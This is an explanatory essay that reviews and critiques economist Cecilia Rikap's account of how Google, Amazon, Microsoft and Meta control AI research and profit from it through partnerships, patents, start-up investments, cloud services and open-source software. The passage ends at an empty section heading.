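# Cecilia Rikap on how Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta seek control of AI

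## Rikap's theory of intellectual monopoly and the question behind the comparison

Cecilia Rikap is an economist who studies how large companies organise research and who profits from the results. Much of her recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI) at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, four American companies. Universities, start-ups, suppliers and volunteer programmers help to make the technology that these companies use and sell. Rikap argues that the four companies draw on this outside work in different ways but with the same result: many organisations help to produce AI, while a few companies keep most of the knowledge and profit.

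Rikap is Associate Professor in Economics and Head of Research at University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. She also holds a research post at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, and taught earlier at City, University of London. Her book *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) sets out the general theory. The comparison of the companies developed over six further works:

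- Rikap and Lundvall (2020), in *Big Tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development*, studied Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The article appeared online in December 2020. Bengt-Åke Lundvall is an innovation economist at Aalborg University in Denmark.
- Rikap and Lundvall (2021), in *Tech Giants' Corporate Innovation Systems*, a chapter of their book *The Digital Innovation Race*, covered Chinese companies as well as American ones.
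- Rikap (2023), in *Same end by different means*, a working paper from City, set Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta side by side.
- Rikap (2024), in *Varieties of corporate innovation systems*, an article in the Review of International Political Economy, labelled Microsoft's strategy "frenemy", Google's "university", Amazon's "secrecy" and Facebook's "application-centred".
- Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), a report that Rikap wrote for a British think tank, dealt with control beyond ownership, her term for steering another organisation, and profiting from it, without owning it.
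- Rikap (2026), in *The Rulers*, a book that came out in August 2026, concentrated on Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### How shared research becomes one company's profit

Rikap's theory starts from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that a firm with a new product or technique earns an extra profit until others catch up. According to a post on the blog Developing Economics (2021), that profit used to end when somebody broke the secret, the patent expired, or another firm came up with something better. Rikap wants to explain why certain companies now keep earning it.

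Part of her answer concerns who does the research. IBM and the large drug companies once did most of their research and development in their own laboratories. Rikap (2024) explains in *Intellectual monopolies as a new pattern of innovation and technological regime* that advances in science and computing then made it possible to split a project into modules, which separate organisations can work on in different parts of the world. For example, a university might develop a mathematical method while a start-up builds a narrow application of it.

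In Rikap's account, a leading company coordinates these modules by setting the general direction and the results it wants, while leaving its partners some freedom in how they get there. The partners are experts in their own module and often know little about the others. They also carry much of the loss if a line of research fails. Rikap calls this arrangement a corporate innovation system, in which one leading company organises and draws on the research of universities, start-ups, suppliers and other firms. Rikap and Lundvall build the system up from smaller units. The organisations that work on one innovation form a circuit, and those that a company involves repeatedly in one technology form a network. The system consists of all the company's networks and its own laboratories.

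The term "corporate innovation system" predates Rikap's work. Ove Granstrand introduced it in 2000 to mean all the actors, activities and resources that matter to the innovative performance of a corporation or a group of collaborating companies. Few scholars took it up, and most of them looked only at how a company arranges its research internally. Rikap and Lundvall included outside organisations again and changed Granstrand's definition in two ways: they restricted it to systems around a single firm, and they added that this firm dominates the rest. The second change matters most to their argument. Granstrand's definition allowed for a partnership of equals, but theirs requires hierarchy, so a researcher who uses it has to show that a given network is hierarchical.

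The leading company keeps for itself the ability to combine the modules. A small biotechnology firm may discover a promising molecule, but a large drug company knows how to run the clinical trials and get the drug approved. In AI, Rikap finds the equivalent in the most general pieces of software, large collections of data and the computing infrastructure on which other firms' applications run. She uses "appropriation" to mean turning jointly produced knowledge into one company's asset, through patents, secrecy, hiring, purchase or contract. Patents are the easiest of these to count, but in software they are not the main one. The technology in a patent may be out of date by the time a rival reads it, and secrecy often protects more. Only 15 per cent of scientific articles on AI disclosed their code, according to a 2020 survey that Rikap cites.

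Exclusive knowledge then brings in intellectual rent, the extra profit a company earns by controlling access to knowledge, data or software. A landlord likewise charges for access to land, but a plot has room for only so many tenants, whereas a company can rent out the same program to any number of customers at very little additional cost.

Baines and Hager (2024), in *Rentiership and Intellectual Monopoly in Contemporary Capitalism*, point out that hardly anyone has tried to measure this rent from companies' financial accounts, which they attribute to the difficulty of saying what counts as rent. This is a problem for Rikap too. When Microsoft sells a cloud service, the price also covers buildings, electricity and engineers' salaries, and the accounts don't show how much of the profit comes from exclusive knowledge.

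The rents pay for more research, which starts the cycle again. A firm that has already innovated is also better at recognising and using what others discover, because new knowledge builds on old. Economists call this advantage absorptive capacity. Firms that fall behind learn less and find it harder to imitate, even where no patent prevents it. In *Capitalism as Usual?*, an essay in New Left Review, Rikap (2023) therefore describes the leading company as a "proactive rentier". A landowner can collect rent without further effort, but Microsoft, which ranked fourth in the world in corporate spending on research and development when she wrote, has to keep spending to stay ahead. Machine learning speeds the process up, since a model can improve as it processes more data. A customer who uses the model through the cloud may therefore help to improve the service while paying for it.

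Rikap calls a company an intellectual monopoly only if it goes through this cycle repeatedly, turning knowledge and data that it produced with others into its own exclusive assets.

### Where the idea came from, and a test of it

The phrase "intellectual monopoly capitalism" comes from the Italian economist Ugo Pagano. Pagano (2014), in *The crisis of intellectual monopoly capitalism*, used it for an economy in which some firms' capital includes exclusive ownership of much of the knowledge that production requires. He emphasized law, especially the 1994 TRIPS agreement, which spread strict intellectual property rules around the world. Rikap (2022), in *From global value chains to corporate production and innovation systems*, keeps this legal history and adds the weakening of American antitrust enforcement and the Bayh-Dole Act, which allowed American institutions to patent the results of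 publicly funded research and license them exclusively to companies. She and others also extended Pagano's account beyond patents to include the control of data and the knowledge of how to put scattered production processes back together.

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine defined intellectual monopoly in 2004 as the power of those who produce ideas to control how others use them. Rikap also departs from this definition, since her monopolist need not have produced the idea. She concedes that scholars are still working out the definition.

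Her 2024 article on patterns of innovation tests part of the theory. Economists had long worked with two patterns. In one, new small firms keep displacing old ones; in the other, a few large firms innovate in-house and stay on top. Rikap proposed a third, in which a stable core of large companies coexists with many small innovators that come and go. She analysed 498,929 patents from 2013 and 2022 in four sectors, and checked how many of the top patent owners were the same in both years, how large a share of patents they held, and how much came from newcomers. Pharmaceuticals and digital data processing fitted the new pattern. Fertilisers resembled the small-firm pattern, and engines the large-firm one.

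That is good evidence of a stable core with a lot of movement around it. It doesn't show whether the core extracts value from the periphery, because such counts do not record what passes between a large company and a start-up. Rikap recognises this gap and supplemented the counts with separate studies of start-up funding and of Amazon's cloud business.

### How an intellectual monopoly differs from an ordinary one

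An ordinary monopolist is the only seller of some product, or nearly so, and can raise the price. Regulators look for monopolists by defining a market and measuring shares. An intellectual monopoly may also hold a dominant share, as Microsoft did with Windows, which ran on about 77 per cent of the world's desktop computers when Rikap published her essay. But Rikap attributes an intellectual monopoly's power to knowledge that other organisations need in order to produce or invent anything.

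Any number of people can use the same knowledge at once, anywhere, so a company that restricts access to it can exclude users worldwide. Knowledge also enters every kind of production, so the monopoly can extend well beyond one industry. In *Who rules the AI age?*, a lecture at the Oxford Internet Institute, Rikap (2025) listed Nestlé, Pfizer, Siemens and Toyota among the large companies that rely on data and AI running on the technology giants' clouds. Such companies can become dependent on Google or Amazon without competing with them. The harm need not appear in prices, since many of the services are free to users. Rikap expects it to appear in what other firms can no longer learn.

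The most distinctive part of her account is that a company can plan the work of firms it does not own. In her clearest example, Apple changed the iPhone's screen weeks before launch, and its contractor Foxconn had to overhaul the assembly line and wake its workers in the middle of the night. Apple decided what happened in a factory that Foxconn owned. An antitrust authority that counts market shares or looks for mergers would miss this kind of control. But a big customer can also force a supplier to act at short notice through buying power alone, so further evidence is needed to show that Apple's control came from exclusive knowledge.

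### One paper, one patent

Suppose a university group and a company's researchers develop a better method for recognising speech and present it in a joint conference paper that anyone can read. The company's engineers then adapt the method to a telephone assistant, using customer recordings that the university has never had access to. The company files a patent on this application in its own name and sells the assistant through its cloud. Although both groups produced the knowledge, only the company owns the application. If that ownership lets it charge more than it otherwise could, the difference is intellectual rent. Some of that money may fund a grant for the same university group, which starts the process again.

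The university gets a publication and perhaps a grant, and it remains free to teach and develop the method. Rikap calls such relations predatory and treats predation as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The example shows that the gains are divided unequally, but not that the university lost anything. That depends on what it could have done with the method on its own. As some evidence of the unequal division, Rikap and Lundvall cite interviews by the journalist Gabriel Popkin, in which academics with grants from technology companies said that the companies avoided discussing new products with them and did not usually share the profits.

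To find the same imbalance on a large scale, Rikap compares papers with patents. Between 2012 and 2021 Microsoft published 15,170 scientific papers, of which 13,343, or 88 per cent, had co-authors from other organisations. Over the same period it had 35,233 patents and shared the ownership of 518, about 1.5 per cent. Rikap divides one share by the other:

(13,343 ÷ 15,170) ÷ (518 ÷ 35,233) ≈ 59.8

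A result of 1 would mean that Microsoft shared patents as often as it shared authorship. Google and Amazon also shared authorship far more often than patents. In *Intellectual monopoly capitalism* (Social Europe, 2021), Cédric Durand and Rikap reported that the three companies had co-authored 78 to 87 per cent of their papers up to 2019 and shared 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of their patents.

The gap is very large, but the calculation compares two totals and does not trace ideas from papers into patents. A company that published basic research with academics and patented only what its own engineers invented would score just as high. Rikap goes too far when she concludes that Microsoft relies on outside scholars and gains exclusive ownership of the resulting innovations in 99 per cent of cases, because the figure covers all of Microsoft's patents, whatever their origin. The ratio is consistent with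 her theory and is a reason to investigate further.

### What "the same end" means

Rikap has described the companies' shared goal in different ways. The title of the City working paper refers to strategies for organising "frontier AI innovation systems", while in the version posted on SSRN, an online archive for research papers, Rikap (2023) describes the companies as seeking to "dominate" AI. Domination is hard to test because it could mean almost any kind of advantage, and a company can organise a research network without gaining much from it. Rikap is more exact in the 2024 journal article, writing that the companies combine several mechanisms "to co-produce and appropriate AI".

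For the four companies to have the same end, each must develop a substantial part of its AI with outside organisations and turn a disproportionate part of the results into assets it controls. The claim would fail for a company that did nearly all its AI research alone. It would also fail if the partners kept the valuable results, or if those results spread so freely that rivals could use them just as well. No fixed percentage makes a share disproportionate, so some judgement is unavoidable.

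This does not require the companies to be equally successful. Rikap found that Google's ways of appropriating AI were not producing clear business advantages, and that Facebook had the narrowest innovation system of the four. Google's case still fits the wider theory awkwardly, because a company that gains exclusive knowledge but earns little from it has reached the end as defined here without collecting the rent that is supposed to pay for the next round.

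Rikap's claim is compatible with competition among the companies. Rikap and Lundvall found that Google, Amazon and Microsoft co-wrote papers, typically on general-purpose technology that is expensive to develop, while competing for cloud customers. Rivalry is also part of the explanation. Rikap draws on the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel, who held that even the largest firms must keep innovating because they are never entirely safe from competitors. She expects Microsoft to lose its intellectual monopoly if it stops investing.

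## Four strategies found in papers, patents and hiring

In a 2023 City working paper and a 2024 journal article, Rikap used the records researchers leave behind to show that the four companies organise AI research in different ways. Her main source is a sample of presentations at the 14 most prestigious AI conferences between 2012 and 2020. Conferences are a sensible place to look because important AI results usually come out there, often long before they appear in a journal.

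Rikap also examined conference committee membership, AI patents, job adverts and double affiliations, where a researcher holds university and company posts at the same time. In her report for Common Wealth, she counts about 100 universities and public research organisations with such researchers. Most were in the United States, with others in Europe, China, Canada, Hong Kong and Israel.

### How to read a network map

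Rikap also mapped the organisations that presented most often between 2018 and 2020. On such a map, each organisation is a point, and a line joins two organisations whose researchers have written a paper together. An organisation with many lines is central in the simplest sense. It can also matter because it lies between others. Network analysts usually measure this by finding the shortest chain of co-authors between each pair of other organisations and counting how often these chains run through the organisation in question.

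For example, take three Chinese universities that all write papers with each other, three American universities that do the same, and one company that writes with all six. Of the 15 pairs of universities, six are in the same country and have a direct link. The other nine are connected only through the company, which acts as a bridge, so the company scores 9 ÷ 15 = 0.6 and every university scores zero. If one of the Chinese universities then writes a paper with one of the American ones, some chains can go around the company, and its score falls to 0.4.

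A real map with hundreds of papers is steadier than that, but the score still depends on which conferences are in the sample. Double affiliations can also distort the score. If a professor who works part-time for Google writes a paper alone and lists both employers, the paper may look like a collaboration between Google and the university.

On Rikap's map, Google and Microsoft were the most important intermediaries. She infers that they could influence organisations they had never worked with directly, through the partners of their partners. The map shows these indirect connections, but not whether either company influenced anyone through them.

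The settings used to draw a map also affect what it shows. The makers of CorText, an online mapping tool, list Rikap's 2024 article among the works that refer to the tool. In a note on a different CorText map, of start-up investors, she writes that she kept the 150 most frequent names and used a measure that favours links to organisations that already have many. If she drew the conference map the same way, large companies would stand out more than on a complete map.

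In the working paper Rikap rates the companies with one to three plus signs, and a minus sign for little or nothing:

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Frenemy | University | Secrecy | Application-centred |
| Conference presentations | +++ | +++ | + | + |
| Seats on conference committees | + | +++ | ++ | ++ |
| Number of AI patents | + | +++ | + | – |
| Double affiliations | +++ | +++ | + | + |
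| Job adverts | ++ | ++ | +++ | + |
| Acquisitions | ++ | +++ | + | ++ |
| Leading investor in start-ups | +++ | ++ | + | – |
| Research topics | General AI, language | The widest range | Many applications, especially language | Computer vision |
| Place in the network | Links China and the West | Central, mainly outside Asia | Tied to leading AI organisations | Narrow |

### Microsoft and its Chinese partners

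Rikap calls Microsoft a "frenemy" because many Chinese organisations, and even direct competitors, belong to its corporate innovation system. In *China's catching-up in artificial intelligence*, Lundvall and Rikap (2022) counted each company's papers up to 2019 in Web of Science, a database of scientific publications. Microsoft had written 4,110 papers with at least one co-author in China, or 23.6 per cent of its total. The share was 8.7 per cent at Amazon and 5.4 per cent at Google. Rikap and Lundvall found 15 Chinese organisations and three more from Hong Kong among Microsoft's 100 most frequent partners between 2014 and 2019. Microsoft also had double affiliations in China, while Google's were mostly American.

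Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia, is part of the explanation. A small team there developed ResNet, a technique that made neural networks much better at tasks such as recognising images by allowing them to have many more layers than before. According to MacroPolo (2019), the team used ResNet to win two leading image-recognition contests in 2015, and by 2017 it was one of the main advances behind AlphaGo Zero, the program that Google's subsidiary DeepMind built to master the board game Go.

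ResNet illustrates Microsoft's position as a bridge, but it fits the idea of appropriation less well. Microsoft's researchers published the technique, and a direct rival built one of its most famous systems on it.

Other American companies did AI research abroad too. According to CSET's *Mapping U.S. Multinationals Global AI R&D Activity*, a survey from a Georgetown University research centre, six American companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, had AI labs around the world, especially in North America, Europe and Asia. Even so, AJ Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, called Microsoft's relationship with China "pretty unique" in The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

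The other half of the "frenemy" label, about competitors, has weaker support. Google was among Microsoft's ten most frequent co-authors between 2014 and 2019, but Google's own top ten included Microsoft and IBM, and Amazon's included Microsoft, Google and IBM. By that measure, Amazon was at least as much of a frenemy as Microsoft, which stands out instead for its links to China.

It is unclear what the Chinese partners gained from working with Microsoft. In her lecture slides *Planning (AI) innovation*, Rikap links Tsinghua University to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and Peking University to large language models. She asks whether the two are dividing up the work within China's research system or producing advanced AI "with (for) Microsoft", but leaves the question open, and it can't be answered from co-authorship data.

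### Google as a "university"

Google was as active at the conferences as Microsoft and had a larger role in running them. At NeurIPS, the main annual machine-learning conference, its employees held nine of the 39 seats on the organising committee. Google also had more papers accepted there in 2022 than any other organisation. Rikap concludes that companies with committee seats decide which papers the conference accepts and which win prizes. She probably overstates the committee's influence. Some members organise workshops or look after sponsors, and a far larger body of reviewers, many of them academics, judges the papers without seeing the authors' names.

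The label "university" refers to Google's work on fundamental questions and its central place in the research field. Of the four companies, Google published papers on the widest range of topics, though they were probably less varied than a real university's. A 2020 study by Joel Klinger and colleagues, which Rikap cites, found that research involving companies was less diverse than academic research. Google also patented some of its work rather than giving it all away, and Rikap rates it highest for AI patents. These dealt with general machine learning, computer storage and self-driving vehicles.

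Rikap's finding that Google gained no clear business advantage from its methods of appropriation is hard to reconcile with her earlier work with Lundvall. They pointed out that Google had about 90 per cent of the internet search market, that data from those searches improved its AI, and that the AI helped Google keep its search engine ahead and target advertisements. So AI was already making Google a lot of money. The finding makes more sense if it refers to new products that Google could sell as AI, where its research had produced fewer results.

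### Amazon, Meta and the trouble with silence

Rikap describes Amazon's strategy as taking in as much knowledge as possible while sharing as little as possible. Amazon spent more on research and development than any other large American technology company, according to the European Commission data she uses, but it published little. In 2019 it had 179 papers in Web of Science, against 683 for Google and 902 for Microsoft. By 2017 it was also offering more AI jobs in the United States than any other company. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, cited by Rikap, found that Google, Amazon and Microsoft recruited the most AI scholars from American and Canadian universities.

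This is plausible, but publications are poor evidence about a secretive company. A short list of papers could mean that Amazon hid its research, or that it did less of the kind that conferences accept. Job adverts don't show which explanation is right, since a company may want engineers to apply methods that others have published. Lundvall and Rikap analysed the wording of Amazon's papers and found frequent references to cloud computing, data centres and predictive models. This suggests that the research was close to Amazon's business, but not whether Amazon kept other research secret.

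Rikap gives Meta the same number of plus signs as Amazon for presentations, committee seats and double affiliations. The two differ in job adverts, patents and, above all, topics. Meta's research concentrated on "action recognition", software that identifies what people in a video are doing, and its patents dealt with its existing platforms and the metaverse, its project for shared virtual worlds. Rikap calls this strategy "application-centred" and finds Meta's innovation system the narrowest of the four. Her label for Meta has the least evidence behind it, because neither of her studies with Lundvall covers the company.

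Each label describes a different aspect of a company. "Frenemy" is about its partners, "university" about the type of research it does, "secrecy" about how much it discloses, and "application-centred" about what its research is for. A company could therefore fit two of them. Amazon, for example, could be both secretive and application-centred, since Rikap says its research is closely tied to its businesses. The labels usefully summarise what stood out about each company, but another researcher with the same data might have chosen different ones.

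### Joint papers and joint patents

For her claim that the companies keep the results for themselves, Rikap relies on the contrast between papers and patents. The counts behind the percentages that she and Lundvall reported are:

- **Amazon:** 719 of its 824 papers up to 2019 had outside co-authors. Of 10,063 patents up to 2017, it shared 13 with other companies and none with universities.
- **Microsoft:** 13,622 of 17,405 papers had outside co-authors. Of 76,109 patents, it shared 150 with companies and 11 with universities.
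- **Google:** 5,305 of 6,447 papers had outside co-authors. It shared about 0.3 per cent of 25,538 patents, and only three of those with a university, Stanford.

On these counts, Rikap's ratio of joint papers to joint patents is about 675 for Amazon, 370 for Microsoft and 270 for Google. Rikap and Lundvall print 87,257, 39,132 and 27,429, which are a hundred times what their own rounded percentages give, presumably because of a misplaced decimal point.

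The size of the ratio is unreliable for another reason. In her later count, which gave Microsoft a ratio of about 60, Rikap found 518 shared patents between 2012 and 2021. That is more than three times the 161 that she and Lundvall found for Microsoft's whole history up to 2017. Either Microsoft started to share many more patents, or the two counts used different definitions of sharing. Ranking the companies by this ratio would therefore be unwise.

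Research partners also have ordinary reasons to avoid joint patents. In the United States, each owner of a joint patent can use it without paying the others or asking their permission, unless they agree otherwise. Two equal partners might well prefer to divide their inventions and patent them separately. A university might patent its part of a joint project alone, and a count of jointly owned patents would miss this. Showing that the technology companies are unusual would require the same figures for companies that nobody suspects of predation.

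Gabriel Popkin's interviews with grant-holders, though few, are stronger and more direct evidence of an unequal relationship than the patent counts. The companies gave these researchers no access to internal data. The grants were small, but Amazon received more than 800 applications in one round and funded 49. For a modest sum, a company learns what hundreds of research groups are working on and gets to choose among them.

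### The comparison with Alibaba and Tencent

If the pattern comes from how large data companies innovate, it should also appear outside the United States. Lundvall and Rikap looked for it at Alibaba, China's largest online retailer, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. Both started publishing much later than the American companies and had each produced fewer than 700 papers by the end of 2019. Alibaba had worked with 427 organisations and Tencent with 366, compared with 4,025 for Microsoft and 766 for Amazon. Lundvall and Rikap give 3,397 for Google, but their earlier article gives almost 2,400 for the same 6,447 papers, so these totals are rough.

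The Chinese companies relied mainly on Chinese universities, as the American companies did on American ones, but they depended more on the United States than the American companies did on China. About 37 per cent of Alibaba's papers and 30 per cent of Tencent's had an American co-author, and Microsoft was one of Alibaba's ten most frequent partners. Alibaba had also placed three of its seven new AI research centres in the United States and only two in China.

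Patents seemed to follow the American pattern. Alibaba and Zhejiang University developed an AI tool that makes product videos and later set up two joint research institutes, but as of May 2021 they had not applied for any joint patents. This is only one partnership, but it was close enough that a joint patent would have been plausible.

Lundvall and Rikap also tried to find out who led the joint work. In science and engineering, the last author of a paper is usually the person who supervised it. Someone from the company was last author on 56 per cent of Alibaba's papers and 51 per cent of Tencent's. On papers with at least one author outside China, the figures fell to 45 and 37 per cent. The companies apparently led about half of their research, and less of it when they worked with co-authors abroad, which is well short of planning the whole system. Counting last authors for Google, Amazon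 and Microsoft would test Rikap's argument better than counting joint papers.

### Influence without orders

Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, whose work Rikap cites, found that Microsoft and Google had the most influence in AI research, measured by citations. Klinger and colleagues found that companies favoured deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and that company papers had more influence than academic ones. Rikap takes this to mean that companies guide the whole field.

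But researchers cite a paper because they find it useful, and they may follow a company's lead without taking instructions from it. ITIF, a Washington think tank, emphasises in *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025) the positive spillovers (benefits to people who did not pay for the work) from research by these four companies and Apple. The spread of ResNet supports this view. Rikap would reply that a company can publish a method and still keep the data and computers that make it profitable. Lundvall and Rikap cite work by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed suggesting that unequal access to computing power may explain why large companies account for so much AI research. If that is right, academics may depend on the companies even when nobody tells them what to study. Publication records cannot show how strong this dependence is, because they do not record who paid for the computers or on what terms.

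The age of the data matters most for Microsoft. Rikap's conference sample ends in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2020, AI researchers in China and the West were working together more than ever before, but they have collaborated less since 2021. Her map therefore shows Microsoft's position between the two groups at about its strongest.

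## Evidence from investments, cloud contracts, open-source software and interviews

In her 2024 report for Common Wealth, Rikap turns from publications to investments, computing contracts and software. The report is based on the idea of control beyond ownership, as in franchising. A hotel chain may own none of the hotels that carry its name, but it owns the brand, tells franchisees how to run their business and takes a share of their revenue.

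Rikap thinks that knowledge, data and computing can give a technology company power over others. In the interview *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (Giussani, 2026), she describes two forms of this power. A company has a chokepoint if it controls something that everyone in a market needs, as Nvidia does with advanced AI chips. It has a panopticon if it can observe the information moving through a whole network and use it to plan what others do. She argues that only Amazon, Microsoft and Google combine several chokepoints with a very wide view of the economy.

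The Common Wealth report shows how differently the four companies use each channel:

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies funded after ChatGPT's release | 50 | 136 | 39 | Not in the top 25 |
| Start-ups of all kinds funded | 823 | 2,445 | 268 | 49 |
| Share of the world cloud market, 2023 | 22% | 11% | 32–34% | None |
| Open-source software that Rikap discusses | VS Code, GitHub | TensorFlow, Android | None | PyTorch, React Native, Llama |

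### Buying DeepMind, investing in OpenAI

Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Microsoft instead invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, invested another $2 billion before ChatGPT came out and committed $10 billion afterwards. Rikap thinks Microsoft made the better choice. It had ChatGPT's technology months before the public did and built it into its own software ahead of its rivals. It could also profit when OpenAI sold to companies such as Salesforce, which would have been more reluctant to buy from Microsoft. And regulators scrutinized the investment less than they would have scrutinized a takeover.

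Rikap adds that Microsoft pushed OpenAI to stop developing more advanced models and build an application from one it already had. If that is right, it is her best example of steering, because Microsoft influenced what OpenAI worked on as well as who sold the results. But her comparison leaves out an advantage of ownership. OpenAI later sold a stake to Amazon, and Google doesn't have to worry about DeepMind doing the same.

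Rikap used Crunchbase, a database of start-ups and their investors, to find out how common such investments were. In February 2024 she listed the AI companies that had received funding since ChatGPT's release and counted how often each investor appeared among a company's top five. Google came third, behind Techstars with 253 companies and Y Combinator with 207, which both specialise in very young firms. She also mapped the investors and found at least one technology giant in every cluster except those for healthcare.

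The counts can't support Rikap's conclusion that these giants control most of the world's AI start-ups. Techstars funded almost twice as many AI companies as Google, and nobody supposes that it controls them. A top-five investor may own very little of a company. Rikap also doesn't say how many companies were in the sample, so the share backed by a technology giant is unknown.

She also reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, or $18 billion. Microsoft's $10 billion commitment to OpenAI would be more than half of that if the total includes the whole commitment. The three companies therefore made small investments in many firms but may have put most of their money into a few, and those large deals are a better place to look for control than the small ones.

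### How the money comes back

Part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was credit for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI used Azure to train and run its models, so some of the investment returned to Microsoft as sales while Microsoft kept its claim on OpenAI's future profits. Microsoft also used OpenAI's requirements to improve Azure's systems for training AI, then offered a standard version to other customers. Rikap calls this kind of return a "double dip".

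Microsoft's revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). At the end of that year, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion. In October, 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) put the revenue for one quarter at $10 billion, nearly 11 per cent of Microsoft's total.

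One year's revenue was thus well above the $13 billion of investment that Rikap lists, so Microsoft cannot simply be getting its own money back. OpenAI is probably paying much of the bill with money from customers and other investors. Prior notes that Microsoft does not disclose its margin on this revenue, so the profit is unknown.

### Renting computers and software

A cloud company rents out computers in its data centres, along with software, data and tools that run on them. Rikap compares the cloud to a supermarket. Netflix, for example, needs thousands of digital services to run its streaming site, and it rents many ready-made ones instead of writing every line of code. A start-up can start the same way without buying a data centre. Rikap accepts that this makes it easier to start a company, but she calls the start-ups "endless rent payers".

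Rikap's main concern is that customers can use the software but can't see how it works. A firm that rents a speech-recognition service sends in recordings and receives text, but it can't study the code, change it or take it to another supplier. *Mapping the cloud* (Rikap, 2023) argues that customers therefore learn less from doing things themselves, and that only large ones can afford to protect their independence, for example by using several clouds at once.

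This is plausible, though firms often rent a service so that their staff can concentrate on something else. A hospital that rents speech recognition may learn less about software but have more time for medicine. Whether it loses overall depends on what it would otherwise have learned. Finding out would require comparing firms that rent with similar firms that build their own.

The evidence that customers find it hard to leave is better. The *Cloud services market study final report* by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that cloud companies charge customers for moving their data out, and that customers have to rework their data and applications to run on a different cloud. These obstacles give a supplier bargaining power over existing customers, even if those customers were free to choose another supplier at the start.

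Cloud providers attract customers with credits, which work like gift vouchers that can be spent only with the issuer. Credits cost the provider little, because the software already exists and a small project uses very little of the provider's computing capacity. Rikap found that in 2018 Amazon gave academics 387 research credits across 216 organisations. The University of California received 49 and Harvard 32, together about a fifth of the total. Amazon also agreed joint calls for research proposals with Latin American institutions, including CONICET, where Rikap holds a post.

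Rikap argues that cloud credits also help the large cloud companies spot successful projects, which they can then buy or copy. The companies do have the opportunity to copy projects, but she would need examples to show that they do so.

### Amazon's marketplace, and a fee that is wrong

Other companies can sell their software through the cloud giants' online marketplaces. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had 6,783 registered partners in its marketplace by January 2023. They ranged from Barracuda Networks, a security company with 49 products there, to 2,374 firms with only one. *Mapping the cloud* describes other businesses that have grown up around the clouds, including firms that train sellers for the certificates they need and outsourced sales teams that bring in customers.

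Rikap writes that most of these sellers depend completely on the technology giants for their revenue. A marketplace listing does not show such dependence, because a firm with one product on AWS may also sell it directly or through Microsoft.

She also writes that Amazon dictates how partners do business, reviewing price changes and limiting how much a seller can raise its prices in a year. Amazon's current guidance for sellers describes a partly looser arrangement. Sellers choose their own pricing model, but a price increase for existing subscribers takes effect only on the first day of the month following a 90-day notice period. A seller that gives notice on 16 March has to wait until 1 July. Amazon still sets the rules, though this one also protects the seller's customers.

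Rikap's figure for the AWS marketplace fee, 30 per cent of each transaction, is wrong. In January 2024, four months before her report came out, AWS (2024) announced a fee of 3 per cent for publicly listed data and for software that customers use over the internet. AWS charges 20 per cent for products that customers run on rented servers, and between 1.5 and 3 per cent for privately negotiated deals. Canalys, a market research firm, put the earlier fee for such software and data at 13 per cent, so the old rate does not explain the mistake either.

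The correction weakens the idea that Amazon makes its money from its partners' sales, but it doesn't undermine another of Rikap's arguments. Software in the cloud needs computing power, and Amazon keeps all the revenue from supplying it. A low fee could attract more sellers, whose products bring in more customers for Amazon's computers. On this view, the marketplace is mainly a way to sell computing, which is a more ordinary business than collecting rent on other people's inventions.

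### Open-source software and Llama

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change. Programmers promoted it partly as an alternative to the closed products of companies such as Microsoft. The technology companies later became some of its biggest supporters, and Rikap thinks they found ways to control and profit from it.

Google released TensorFlow and Meta released PyTorch, both sets of tools for building machine-learning systems. When such tools become standard, developers learn to write software that works well with the products of the company that released them. Outside developers also help improve the tools. In 2018, people from outside the company made up 41 per cent of contributors to TensorFlow, 59 per cent to Microsoft's code editor VS Code and 83 per cent to Meta's React Native, a tool for building apps.

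These percentages count every contributor equally, whether they corrected one spelling mistake or spent the whole year on the project, so company employees may still have written most of the code. Many outside contributors also work for other firms that use the software, and those firms benefit from the improvements too.

A standard also doesn't necessarily stay under one company's control. PyTorch overtook TensorFlow among researchers, and in 2022 Meta handed PyTorch over to a foundation that several companies govern. Rikap's example of GitHub is stronger. In 2018 Microsoft paid $7.5 billion for GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It then used public code from the site to train Copilot, a programming assistant that it sells. The programmers had published their code for others to use, but Microsoft keeps Copilot's inner workings to itself.

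Llama, Meta's family of language models, is open-weight, meaning that Meta published the trained parameters but not the training data. The first version leaked by accident, and Meta then made openness its strategy. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that outside developers would improve Llama, that it might become an industry standard and that openness helped Meta recruit. Meta also had little to lose, because its revenue did not depend on selling access to models.

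Rikap points to a "hidden clause" in Llama's licence that requires companies with more than 700 million active users to get separate permission from Meta. She sees it as a way to stop others from building too big a business on Llama without paying. But the clause was in the published licence, and in Llama 2 it applied only to companies that were already that large when Meta released the model. It kept Llama from Meta's largest rivals but did little to hold back new ones, because a start-up that grew past 700 million users later would not have needed permission.

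Llama also shows a weakness in Meta's position. Meta sells no cloud computing, so firms often run Llama on computers they rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Those three companies can earn money from a model that Meta paid to develop.

### What the interviews add

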